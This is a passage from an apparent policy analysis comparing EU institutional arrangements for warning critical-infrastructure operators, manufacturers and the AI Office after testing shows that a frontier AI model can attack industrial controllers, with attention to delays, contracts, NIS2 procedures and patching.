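The network could easily lose this advantage. If it waited a day for a second institute to repeat the test, operators would get the warning at hour 38, no sooner than in the slowest cases. Promising developers a few weeks to fix a problem before telling the AI Office would be worse, because the model would already be on sale. The network should therefore warn first and repeat the test afterwards, and any such promise should exclude threats to critical infrastructure. It would also have to accept a greater risk of leaks, since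 people in 27 countries would know about an unrepaired flaw. The first summary should name the controller and explain how to isolate it, but leave out how the attack works.

**A separate EU body tests the model.** The developer is the body's client and receives the result at hour 8. If the contract doesn't cover emergencies, the body may need the developer's permission to tell anyone else. The table assumes that getting permission takes 24 hours. A developer that wanted to protect its launch could take longer, and the AI Office might again learn of the danger only from the Model Report. The body would understand the attack at least as well as a national institute would, but it would know less about the plants.

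A single clause in the contract would remove most of this delay. The AI Office could likewise reduce delay by agreeing in advance with the national CSIRTs on what it may send them. With such agreements, operators everywhere could have a warning at hour 14 under any of the four views. The network does best in the table because its design includes agreeing on rules in advance. The remaining differences are in who can put pressure on the developer and who knows the plants.

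Under all four views, someone also has to tell the controller's manufacturer. NIS2 requires each country to have a procedure for this, with a CSIRT acting as go-between if necessary. The European Commission wants governments to update these procedures because AI shortens the time between a flaw's discovery and an attack. It also wants ENISA to look for ways to help AI developers share information about threats.

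Operators have a difficult job even when they are warned promptly. The Commission says that AI currently finds flaws faster than it helps repair them, and that applying a repair is harder than publishing one. The manufacturer might need weeks to write an update, and a water company cannot restart its pumps whenever it likes. Until the update is installed, operators can disconnect the controllers from the internet and limit who can reach them. Delaying the model's release by a month would help them more than a warning one day earlier. Of the European bodies involved, only the Commission could try to force such a delay.
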